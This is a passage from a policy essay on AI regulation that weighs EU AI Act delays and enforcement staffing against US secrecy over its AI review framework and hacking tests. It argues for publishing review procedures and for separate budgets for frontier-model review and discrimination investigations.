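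How long a "temporary" pause would last depends on how quickly officials can write rules, and the European experience is discouraging. The standards for high-risk AI were late even though the AI Act had been in force for two years. In Europe, companies can carry on while the standards are unfinished, so the delay harms the people they use the software to assess. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, developers would have to wait, along with anyone who would have benefited from their work. Legislators could reduce the harm in either case by setting a date on which simpler rules take effect if officials haven't finished the full ones.

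Security can also conflict with public scrutiny. There is a good case for keeping the American hacking tests secret, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to pass, and attackers could learn from them too. The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker, yet the administration hasn't published the voluntary framework that the June order called for. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to release the framework so that Congress could use it in writing laws.

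The coalition has the better argument. The government could publish who reviews a model, how long they have, what happens if they find a problem and how a company can appeal, while keeping the test questions classified. Without that information, nobody outside the government can check whether officials treat companies equally, and people worried about discrimination or fraud can't find out whether the reviewers consider those harms.

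The two concerns compete for regulators' time, which is perhaps the most ordinary conflict between them and may do the most damage. According to UA.News, more than a year after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities that enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The AI Office in Brussels supervises the most advanced models and also handles some complaints about nudification tools, so it has to divide its time between the two concerns.

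Money for more staff would ease this, but the two jobs require somewhat different people. Examining an advanced model takes security specialists and machine-learning engineers, whom AI companies pay far more than governments do. Investigating biased hiring takes statisticians and employment lawyers, whom governments already employ. A legislature could therefore give each kind of work its own budget, so that officials don't move staff off hiring investigations after alarming news about rogue agents.
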